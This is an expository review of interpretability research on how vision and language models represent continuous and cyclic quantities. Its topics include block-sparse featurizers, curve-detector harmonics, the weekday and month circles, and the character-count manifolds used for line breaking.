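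They trained SAEs on sums of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when they could use about four entries at a time. With very few entries they shattered the shapes, and with more than about four they diluted them. On Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, five SAE designs typically diluted the manifolds and needed far more entries than a manifold had dimensions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where many of these researchers work, gives the example of temperature, in which one dictionary entry is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single curve.

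This complicates the method of Engels and colleagues, who looked for multidimensional features by grouping entries with similar directions. Entries on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and entries a quarter-circle apart are no more similar in direction than entries for unrelated features. Bhalla and colleagues tested several grouping methods on entries for colours, days of the week and temperature. Grouping by similarity of direction failed to separate the three, but grouping by statistics on which entries are active together worked much better. This is partly because entries that tile the same manifold tend not to be active together, so when one is active, those further round the circle are not.

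*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) includes rotations and reflections in the dictionary's training. The encoder takes mixed3b's activations for one image, and the decoder predicts the activations for that image and for a set of rotated and reflected copies. Each dictionary entry therefore contains one direction for each of these images. Two entries for the same kind of curve at different orientations should contain the same directions in a different cyclic order, which gives a principled way to match them. However, the entries are still separate, and the set of rotations is finite.

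### Selecting blocks by their length

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced the single directions with groups. Their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) writes an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G·D_G,

where each D is a block of b directions, each z is a list of b numbers, and most of the lists are zero. To find the lists, the BSF multiplies x by a learned matrix, cuts the result into blocks, calculates the length of each block and keeps the k longest. The numbers can be negative, so a block reaches its whole subspace and not just a wedge of it.

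The BSF selects blocks by length, so a block's direction doesn't affect the choice. Suppose it can keep only one of two blocks, with values (3, 4) and (4.5, 0). It keeps the first, which has length 5, over the second, which has length 4.5. If the first block's feature rotates until its values are (5, 0), its length is still 5 and the BSF still keeps it. A method that kept the block with the largest single value would choose the second block before the rotation and the first block after it, so it could drop a feature just because the feature's angle had changed.

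There is also a statistical argument for this design. Assume that each block is usually off, that when it is on every point within some radius is equally likely, and that the noise is Gaussian. The most probable code is then the one that minimises

½·|x − zD|² + λ·(number of active blocks).

The constant λ depends on the noise level, on how often blocks are active and on how much space a block covers. Activating a block adds a fixed penalty, which stays the same wherever the activation lies within the block. An ordinary SAE penalizes every active entry, which is why it divides a continuous range of values among many entries that each cover a small part of it.

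Fel and colleagues built three versions of the BSF and used the Grassmannian BSF for most of their experiments. It requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular and have unit length, so z has the same length as the block's contribution to x.

They first tested the idea on artificial data with 128 known factors. Half of the factors were single directions and half were shapes such as circles and spheres, and each data point was the sum of four factors. For each factor, they measured how much of its variance the best-matching block reconstructed. The three BSFs had average R² values between 0.93 and 0.97, where the best achievable was 0.99. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best-fitting entries as the factor had dimensions. Because these data follow exactly the model that BSFs assume, the test shows that the method works under that assumption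 but doesn't show whether real networks satisfy it.

For real activations, Fel and colleagues compared the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits largely because it is easier to specify which parts are active. Choosing 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while choosing 48 separate entries out of the 12,288 in those blocks (three per block, or b = 3) takes about 449. In DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels, Grassmannian BSFs with blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and all of them beat single directions. Description length changes little near the best block size, so Fel and colleagues trust the advantage of blocks more than any exact size.

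### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues then trained a Grassmannian BSF on InceptionV1 with 16 dimensions per block, far more than the two a circle needs. They drew curves at orientations through a full 360 degrees and found one block that stayed active at all of them. As the drawn curve rotates, the block's contribution traces a closed loop in its 16-dimensional subspace. They split this loop into angular harmonics.

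The table gives each harmonic's share of the variance, excluding the constant part. The last row is a separate calculation, not a result from the paper. It assumes a population of identical neurons with Gaussian tuning curves, each with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

| Response | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Network's raw response to the curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
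| Null: first harmonic only, passed through the block | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null: first harmonic plus noise, passed through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Calculation: neurons with 20-degree tuning | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The first three harmonics account for 89 per cent of the block's variance. Fel and colleagues stop at the third, but the fourth is more than half as strong, so the cut-off is a matter of convenience.

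The two nulls test whether the higher harmonics are real. In the first, Fel and colleagues removed everything except the first harmonic from the block's input. The output also contained only the first harmonic, so the block doesn't create higher ones. In the second, they replaced the removed part, which made up 56 per cent of the input's variance, with random noise of the same energy. The second and third harmonics in the real response were 470 and 314 times as strong as in this null.

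These ratios rule out noise and the BSF as sources of the harmonics, but they don't show that training produced them. The noise was independent at each of 1,800 angles, so its variance spread over 900 harmonics, with almost none in any one of them. Any response that changes smoothly with angle concentrates its variance in the first few harmonics, whatever it encodes. For example, the pixels of a blurred drawing would pass the same test as the drawing rotated. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of InceptionV1 would be a better test of the effect of training.

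### Six dimensions for one angle

Harmonics 1, 2 and 3 contain the frequencies ±1, ±2 and ±3, so T is six, and by the steering theorems a subspace needs at least six dimensions to steer them. Including the fourth harmonic raises the minimum to eight dimensions and the share of variance covered to 96 per cent.

A closed curve can contain several harmonics without having a separate plane for each. For example, a circle with unevenly spaced angles lies in a single plane, although it fails the matrix check. Fel and colleagues report that the response curve winds exactly once in the first harmonic's plane, twice in the second's and three times in the third's, which suggests that the planes are separate. If so, one matrix that rotates them at rates 1, 2 and 3 would move the response correctly for this set of drawings.

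But fitting a matrix to one orbit is easy. A harder test is whether the same matrix also works for curves with other radii and colours, or for photographs. Fel and colleagues don't report such a test, but it would be worth running because *Curve Detectors* found that the neurons respond to a wider range of orientations when a curve bends more sharply. Changing the radius should therefore change the relative strengths of the harmonics and move the response to a different orbit, though a matrix with the right planes and rates could still describe both.

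The six dimensions also affect how to read a more general result from Fel and colleagues. They used stable rank, normally the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction, to measure how many dimensions each block in DINOv3 actually uses. The average levelled off at about three, even in blocks with 16 dimensions, and they concluded that visual concepts are typically two- to four-dimensional.

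If each harmonic's variance divides evenly between the two axes of its plane, the strongest direction has half of the strongest harmonic's 59 per cent, or 29.5 per cent, and the curve block's stable rank is 100/29.5, or about 3.4. (Applying the same formula to the covariance matrix, as the paper's wording might imply, gives about 2.3.) A block can therefore have a stable rank near three and still need six or eight dimensions to represent a single angle. A three-dimensional block, the size used for most of the DINOv3 experiments, would hold one harmonic and half of another, so a periodic variable with several strong harmonics would have to spread over several blocks.

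### Is it an oriented-energy code?

The curve block only loosely resembles an oriented-energy code like the one in the early visual cortex, which is how Fel and colleagues describe it. Freeman and Adelson's oriented energy contains only even harmonics, while the odd harmonics 1 and 3 account for 71 per cent of the block's variance. Unlike oriented energy, the block can therefore distinguish a curve from the same curve turned upside down. It more closely resembles the responses of Simoncelli and Farid's wedge filters, which combine odd and even harmonics for a similar reason.

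The length of the block is a better match for the energy. Fel and colleagues say later in the same paper that energy models discard the position within a subspace, while a BSF keeps it. An earlier layer of InceptionV1 also has neurons that behave more like the energy model. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes these "complex Gabor" neurons, which detect edges but are relatively insensitive to small changes in position. The layer before that contains pairs of filters with opposite signs, and combining the two filters in a pair covers positions that either one misses.

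The harmonics might also explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond to curves at two orientations 180 degrees apart. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that these neurons read the second harmonic. That is right for a neuron that responds equally to both orientations, since its tuning curve has no odd harmonics.

Weaker secondary responses, which *Curve Detectors* calls echoes, depend on the balance between the harmonics. Suppose we add an echo of half the height to a bump with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. This halves the amplitude of the odd harmonics and increases that of the even ones by half, so the second harmonic goes from less than half the energy of the first to about four times as much. The ten neurons in mixed3b have no echoes, but their single bumps still contain a second harmonic, so finding one in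 the block is not evidence that the neurons' responses repeat every 180 degrees.

### Sunlight and pretzels

Fel and colleagues also tried to connect blocks in DINOv3 to a physical variable. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun around and above each one, then ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. Of the two highest-ranked blocks, one tracked how much sunlight reached the object and the other the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot.

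This is good evidence that the blocks respond to lighting and not to particular objects, but weaker evidence about direction. The experimenters controlled the direction of the sun, and the length of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every elevation. The position within the block also ordered patches by illumination, but Fel and colleagues don't measure how well it predicts the sun's angle. They also chose the blocks using the same twelve objects. With thousands of blocks to choose from, some would follow the lighting fairly well by chance, and a comparison with shuffled sun positions would show how well.

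Two other results from DINOv3 favour blocks over single directions, but neither depends on direction within a block encoding a value. The best single block identified object classes more accurately than the best single direction, although the classifier could also choose the best direction within the block. Maps of where each feature is active were also smoother for blocks, by a factor of about five for four-dimensional blocks in one setting.

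Fel and colleagues intervened in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a model that generates images from text. They found a 16-dimensional block that represents pretzels, asked the model for a pretzel, and held the block at a chosen point for four generation steps. Different points produced pretzels with different twists and knots. For hats, men and cups of coffee, they fitted a grid to the points that each block normally occupies and generated an image for each grid position. Neighbouring positions gave similar images, with gradual changes in features such as the shape of a hat's brim.

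Moving within a block therefore affects the output. But a pretzel's shape has no known parameter, so we can't check whether doubling the turn doubles the effect. The interventions could also change the block's length as well as its direction, and no reported control made an equally large change elsewhere. Fel and colleagues argue that an arbitrary direction could spoil the image, but they don't measure how often it does.

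Set against the four checks for calling a direction a value, the results look like this:

| Feature | Predicts the value on new inputs | Changes by the predicted matrix | Exceeds noise and chance | Changes behaviour to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves in InceptionV1 | Not reported | Partly: a full turn of the input, but no matrix tested on other curves | Partly: independent noise only | Not tested |
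| Lighting in DINOv3 | Partly: length follows brightness across objects | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pretzels and other objects in SDXL | No known value | No known transformation | Not tested | Partly: images change gradually, but no value or controls |

The curve block is the strongest evidence that direction encodes a continuous value, because we know how far the input curve has rotated, and the block's response completes a full turn when the curve does. The missing intervention would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could rotate the block's contribution by 30 degrees in the first harmonic's plane, 60 in the second's and 90 in the third's, then check whether later layers respond as though the curve had rotated by 30 degrees.

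### Are tuned neurons the natural units?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the practice of replacing neurons with learned features. Cammarata, who had led the study of curve neurons and co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*, argues that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks, and that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. In versions of InceptionV1 with improved architecture, nearly every neuron in the last layer became easy to interpret.

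Others reached similar conclusions about language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that can be described concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features.

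Another argument for the neuron view of curves is that InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, so the neurons' own axes affect what the network computes, whereas the axes within a BSF block are arbitrary. *Curve Circuits* (2021) also describes a hand-built network that reimplements the curve-detecting algorithm, with artificial neurons that respond much like the natural ones over a range of orientations and radii.

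Even when a neuron has one clear function, its response alone may not identify a curve's orientation. For example, if a neuron prefers curves at 0 degrees and its tuning curve has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a response at 61 per cent of its maximum could come from a curve at 20 degrees, a curve at −20 degrees or a fainter curve at 0 degrees. A second neuron with the same tuning width that prefers 36 degrees helps to distinguish these cases, because it would respond at 73 per cent of its maximum to the curve at 20 degrees and at 2 per cent to the one at −20 degrees. The pattern of responses across neurons, which is the direction of their joint activation vector, encodes the orientation.

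The two descriptions can fit the same responses. As a curve rotates, the activations of a tuned population trace a loop in the space the neurons span, and we can split this loop into harmonics. If all the neurons have tuning curves of the same shape, each harmonic's share of the variance is the same as in one neuron's tuning curve. For a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the calculated shares in the table of harmonics are close to those in InceptionV1's raw response. We should therefore expect these harmonics from neurons like those in *Curve Detectors*, and finding them in a block is not evidence against the neurons. Conversely, a weighted sum of the block's coordinates can produce a bump at any orientation, or two bumps, as in a double-curve neuron.

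How many neurons a model uses at a time is a separate question from whether each one is interpretable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the essay, measured how many neurons 23 language models need to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If several of those neurons encode one variable together, labelling them one at a time could miss that variable, as could labelling the entries of an SAE one at a time.

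If the ten curve neurons were the only ones that represented orientation, the activation vector would get shorter as a curve rotated into one of the gaps in the circle, and equal rotations would move the vector by unequal amounts. No length-preserving matrix could then describe the rotation. The double-curve neurons and others may even this out. The BSF block stays active in the gaps, but this doesn't show that its length stays constant or that its direction turns at a steady rate.

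## Testing language models, where the input is not rotated or shifted

The nearest equivalent to rotating a sentence is to replace words in a fixed cycle, such as changing each day of the week to the next, so that "Monday" becomes "Tuesday" and "Sunday" becomes "Monday". Doing this seven times restores the original text, so the replacements form a group with seven members. If a model's vectors for the seven days are evenly spaced in order around a circle, one matrix maps each vector to the next by rotating the plane of the circle 51.4 degrees.

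That much of the theory still holds, but replacing words, unlike rotating an image, changes what the input means and provides no examples between one day and the next. As with the autoencoders trained on only four orientations, a perfect fit at the seven days doesn't show what the model would do with a point halfway between two of them.

### How word counts produce harmonics

A language model can represent the months as points on a circle, even though its training doesn't assign them angles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to how often words appear near one another. The theory is about word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word a single vector and learn only from counts of nearby words.

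For two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them close together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The theory uses the quantity

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero if the words appear together only as often as chance would produce, and positive if they do so more often. Embedding models learn the strongest eigenvectors of the table of these values. Suppose that the value for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that it is the same for January and February as for November and December. The table is then a circulant matrix, so its eigenvectors are harmonics. Month number m gets the vector

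(a₁ cos 30m°, a₁ sin 30m°, a₂ cos 60m°, a₂ sin 60m°, …).

Moving forward one month rotates the representation by 30 degrees in the first plane and 60 degrees in the second. The same kind of block matrix rotates a filter's responses, although no image or filter is involved here.

The strengths a₁, a₂, … depend on how quickly the association between months fades as they get further apart in time. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits the real counts well. If the association decays over about half a year, their formula gives the second harmonic 27 per cent of the energy of the first, and the third harmonic 12 per cent. A plot of the two strongest dimensions therefore shows a circle, and adding further dimensions makes it ripple.

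Real text fits this pattern only approximately. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measured the fit in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The gap between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how strongly they were associated. From one month to the next, the embeddings turned by a median of 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, instead of exactly 30 and 60. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months.

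The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts of how often two months appear together. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August"), and these words are enough to place each month on the circle.

Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings, but the shapes they predicted also match the internal representations of large language models. We should therefore expect the statistics of text to produce a circle of months, whether or not the model ever uses it to calculate.

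Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other groups, replacing harmonics with irreducible representations. One of their examples, musical transposition, is similar to rotating an image, because moving every chord in a piece by the same interval produces another piece of music. Together with an operation that exchanges major and minor chords, the twelve transpositions form a group of 24 members. In 371 chorales by Bach, this symmetry accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in which chords appear near each other. In ChordBERT, a language model for chord sequences, the average activations for the 24 chords matched the predicted arrangement with a cosine similarity of 0.91.

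Another example involves a continuous group, the rotations of three-dimensional space. If the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics in sets of three, five, seven and so on, the same sets used to steer functions under these rotations. Storan and colleagues found these sets in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. But the stars' positions are fixed, so an experimenter can't rotate the sky in an input sentence and check whether the activations change to match.

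### Does the model calculate with the circle?

Engels and colleagues defined an irreducible feature in purely statistical terms. Real features seldom meet the definition perfectly, so the researchers used two indices to measure how close each one comes. One index is the smallest amount of information that two perpendicular coordinates share, over all rotations of the plane. The other is the largest fraction of points that lie close to a single line. Among 1,000 groups of dictionary entries from GPT-2, a combined score ranked the days of the week 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

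A high score doesn't mean that the model uses the feature. Three models were tested for this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every interval up to a full cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

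Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a map from the activations to a circle with the days in order. They then moved the point for the day in the prompt to the position of another day and set everything else in the activation vector to its average, so the model could get the day only from the circle. They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new day scored on average 2.58 higher than the original answer, which corresponds to a probability about 13 times as large. The difference was 2.01 when they instead used the plane they had found from SAE entries. In the early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector.

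They also moved the point to other radii and to 100 different angles. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, so the direction in this plane selects the day. But because the answer must be one of seven days, the plane would divide into seven wedges whether the angle encoded a continuous value or seven separate labels.

Even then, the model may not reach its answer by rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, and found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The main evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When they copied the part of the activations that represents the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction made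 it answer 14, and sometimes 114, but never a month.

The sum does have a circular representation, but its periods are based on the decimal system. Feucht and colleagues could read the sum as a phase in planes with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 14 and 114 have the same phase in all of these planes, which is consistent with the model's tendency to confuse them. When the researchers set the phases to those of a different sum, the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours changed to match. They had to scale the vectors to ten times their normal length to get this effect, so other parts of the activation probably encode the sum as well.

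The two studies are compatible because they looked at different places in the model. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word "August" in the prompt, before the addition. That circle encodes the starting month. Feucht and colleagues found that the addition takes place at the last word of the prompt, around layer 18, where no circle of months is present. A circle appears at that word only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

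In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found that the direction of the whole activation vector in the later layers controls the next word, while its length has little effect. This is partly a result of the models' architecture, in which each layer rescales the vector to a standard length before using it. The finding also concerns direction in thousands of dimensions, most of which are unrelated to the calendar.

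### Removing a subspace and turning a vector within it

An experiment can show that a model depends on a subspace without showing that directions within it stand for different values. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) is an example. Its autoencoder works much like the block-sparse featurizer but also penalises groups that use more dimensions than necessary.

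They applied it to layer 8 of Mistral 7B with eight directions per group, and picked the groups that best detected the names of months and weekdays. The test prompts repeated a sentence and stopped before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the first "Monday", they removed the part of the activation in the weekday group's subspace. They then added up the model's probabilities for all seven weekdays as the next word.

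| What they removed | Total probability of month names | Total probability of weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subspace of the matching group | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Subspace of another group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Random vector of the same length | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The controls rule out the possibility that any change of this size would have had the same effect. But the measure is the total probability of all weekday names, so it would have stayed at 90 per cent if an intervention had changed a 90 per cent probability of "Monday" into a 90 per cent probability of "Thursday". The drop to 45.2 per cent therefore shows that the subspace matters for naming a weekday, but not whether its directions determine which weekday is named.

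Their other main experiment has the same limitation. They averaged a group's contribution over many month names and added twice this average at an unrelated noun. This raised the total probability of month names from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent. But averaging over months evenly spaced around a circle cancels the circular component and leaves what all the months have in common, so the added vector promotes months in general.

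Two of their other results concern the individual names. Using the six coordinates of a single group in GPT-2, a simple classifier identified the member of a family, such as the weekday, 86.2 per cent of the time, averaged over ten families. The best ordinary SAE reached 68.9 per cent with up to six entries. They also report that moving an activation around the ring in Mistral changes which days or months the model predicts. Dalili and Mahdavi caution that finding a subspace doesn't automatically provide meaningful coordinates inside it.

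### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the weekday circle represented time continuously, twelve hours would correspond to a turn of 25.7 degrees, and late on Monday would lie close to early on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues looked for this in layer 30 of Mistral, using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases moved towards the previous day and the late phrases towards the next.

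Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured how far the time of day moves a weekday's vector within the weekday plane. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations for sentences that gave one of 22 clock times and one of the seven days. The vector moved in the expected direction but never by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. The model does represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane, which contains only 0.2 per cent of the variation between hours.

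An intervention led to the same conclusion. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring had almost no effect on the predicted hour. If positions between days encoded the time of day, the prediction should have shifted by about twelve hours. A change of equal size along the direction outside the ring that separates late from early shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

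Earlier, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had provided apparent evidence for a continuous ring. Moving activations along a curve fitted through the days shifted the model's answers smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while moving them in a straight line made the answers jump between non-neighbouring days. This is a good reason to follow the curve when steering from one day to another. But we would also expect probability to shift gradually from "Monday" to "Tuesday" if steering only blended the two labels.

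The response also depends on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation in layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed fairly smoothly. When they moved it in layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also measured how strongly the later layers react to small changes around each point. The reaction was weakest at the seven days and along seven spokes running outwards from the centre. Earlier studies had found such stable regions around naturally occurring activations, which suggests that the model does not normally produce the activations between the days.

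The model has seven words for weekdays, which could produce seven steps regardless of how it represents time. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement without the weekday words in the output, and the steps became smaller but remained.

They also checked whether ordinary text produces activations between the days. In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations fell into seven clusters with nothing between them. Even sentences that expressed doubt between two days didn't fill the gaps. Doubt changed the activation's length more than its direction. This resembles the Linköping convention, in which direction represents the kind of structure and length represents certainty, except that here only seven directions are meaningful.

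### Counting characters on an open curve

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the maximum that fit, and the length of the next word. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

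When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that, unlike the one for weekdays, has two ends. It took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the averages' variance, so the count does not lie along a single direction, even though a weighted sum of the activations predicts it well, with an R² of 0.985.

A dictionary of sparse features represents the same curve with ten separate detectors, each active over a range of character counts. One responds between about 35 and 55, and another between 45 and 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard it as equally valid to say that the model combines many discrete features through many connections or that it moves along a single curve. They call the extra effort of working with the discrete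 features a "complexity tax", though they relied on those features to find the curve.

The six dimensions affect what the model writes. Removing them harmed its predictions mainly at line breaks. In one prompt with a 42-character line, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

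The model also transforms the curve itself, using attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. An attention head multiplies the vectors of the current word and an earlier word by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. If the dot product is large, the head attends to the earlier word. Here the current word's vector encodes the character count, and the last line break's vector encodes the line width. Some heads shift the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full.

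In a simplified version with one circle, each character corresponds to 2 degrees, so a count of 42 lies at 84 degrees and a width of 50 lies at 100 degrees. A head that rotates the counts by 16 degrees aligns this count with the width, and the cosine between them is 1. For a count of 20, the cosine is 0.72, which is a weak contrast, but in a third harmonic, where all the angles are three times as large, it is −0.67. Using several harmonics makes the signal much sharper. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the dot product would be the count times the width, which increases as the line gets longer instead of peaking near the end.

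Several heads apply different shifts, and the model combines their outputs. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, similar to how a single harmonic can leave an angle ambiguous.

A matrix can slide the curve along itself, as steering does with a response vector, but only approximately, because the curve is open. Karkada and colleagues derived the shape of such a curve for historical years. Its components are waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers, and each frequency appears only as a sine or only as a cosine. A shift turns a sine into a mixture of both, so no finite number of these components passes the closure test. On the character curve, the detectors also cover wider ranges at higher counts, so equal steps in the count don't correspond to equal turns. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues found that pure harmonics capture at most 10 per cent less of the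 variance than the best possible components, so a matrix that shifts them evenly should be a fair approximation.

The curve of counts can't come from word statistics as the circle of months does, because a count of 42 is not a word in the text. Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve by adding up the lengths of the words. Gurnee and colleagues explain its shape by the model's need to keep 150 values distinguishable in a few dimensions, with neighbouring values similar and distant ones unrelated. For values on a circle, the best solution again keeps the strongest harmonics of a circulant matrix. The same geometry can thus arise for different reasons, so we can't infer its origin from its shape alone.

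*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found meaningful intermediate points on an open curve, in language models' representations of normal distributions with different means. Moving an activation along the curve from a mean of 300 towards 500 produced predictions with the new mean and nearly the original spread. When the activation was instead moved in a straight line towards the one for 700, the predicted distribution was much wider by the time its mean reached 500.

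### A group action, a short cycle and an open curve

These results fall into three cases. The first is a true group action, where we can transform a whole input, as when we transpose a piece of music. The second is cyclic variables with few values, such as weekdays and months. The third is ordered values on an open curve, such as character counts. The table applies the four checks to each case, and treats the time of day separately from the choice of weekday or month.

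| What direction might encode | Predicts the value on new inputs | Changes by the predicted matrix | Exceeds noise and chance | Changes behaviour to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposition of a chord | Unclear: averages over all pieces | Partly: averages fit the predicted planes | Unclear | Not tested |
| Which weekday or month | Yes: text falls into seven weekday clusters | Partly: nearly equal steps between months in word embeddings | Yes: months fit far better than shuffled months | Yes: moving the point changes the answer |
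| Time of day, between weekdays | Hardly: at most 6.3 degrees | No: the turn is far too small | No: unrelated phrases have similar effects | No: the predicted hour barely changes |
| Number of characters in a line | Yes: typical error of about 5 characters | Approximately: attention heads shift the curve | Yes: the error is small for a range of 150 | Yes: a substituted count changes the line break |

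Only the character count has reasonable support on all four checks, so direction encodes a value there, to within about five characters. For weekdays, direction is a label. The labels have a meaningful order and the model uses them, but no one has found that the points between them represent anything. Months are probably similar, although Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays.

A true group action is not enough to make direction a continuous value. Chord transposition, for example, has only twelve steps, so a matrix could describe it perfectly even if every direction were one of a few labels. One could transpose whole pieces, track ChordBERT's activations, and then rotate the activations directly to see whether the predicted chords move by the same interval.

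Direction isn't necessarily a label just because a feature is cyclic. Gurnee and colleagues point out that hues and dates of the year also lie on closed, rippled curves, and both have far more than seven values. The weekday tests would work on them with little change. An experimenter could move an activation along the curve from 3 March to 17 March and check whether the model treats the halfway point as 10 March.
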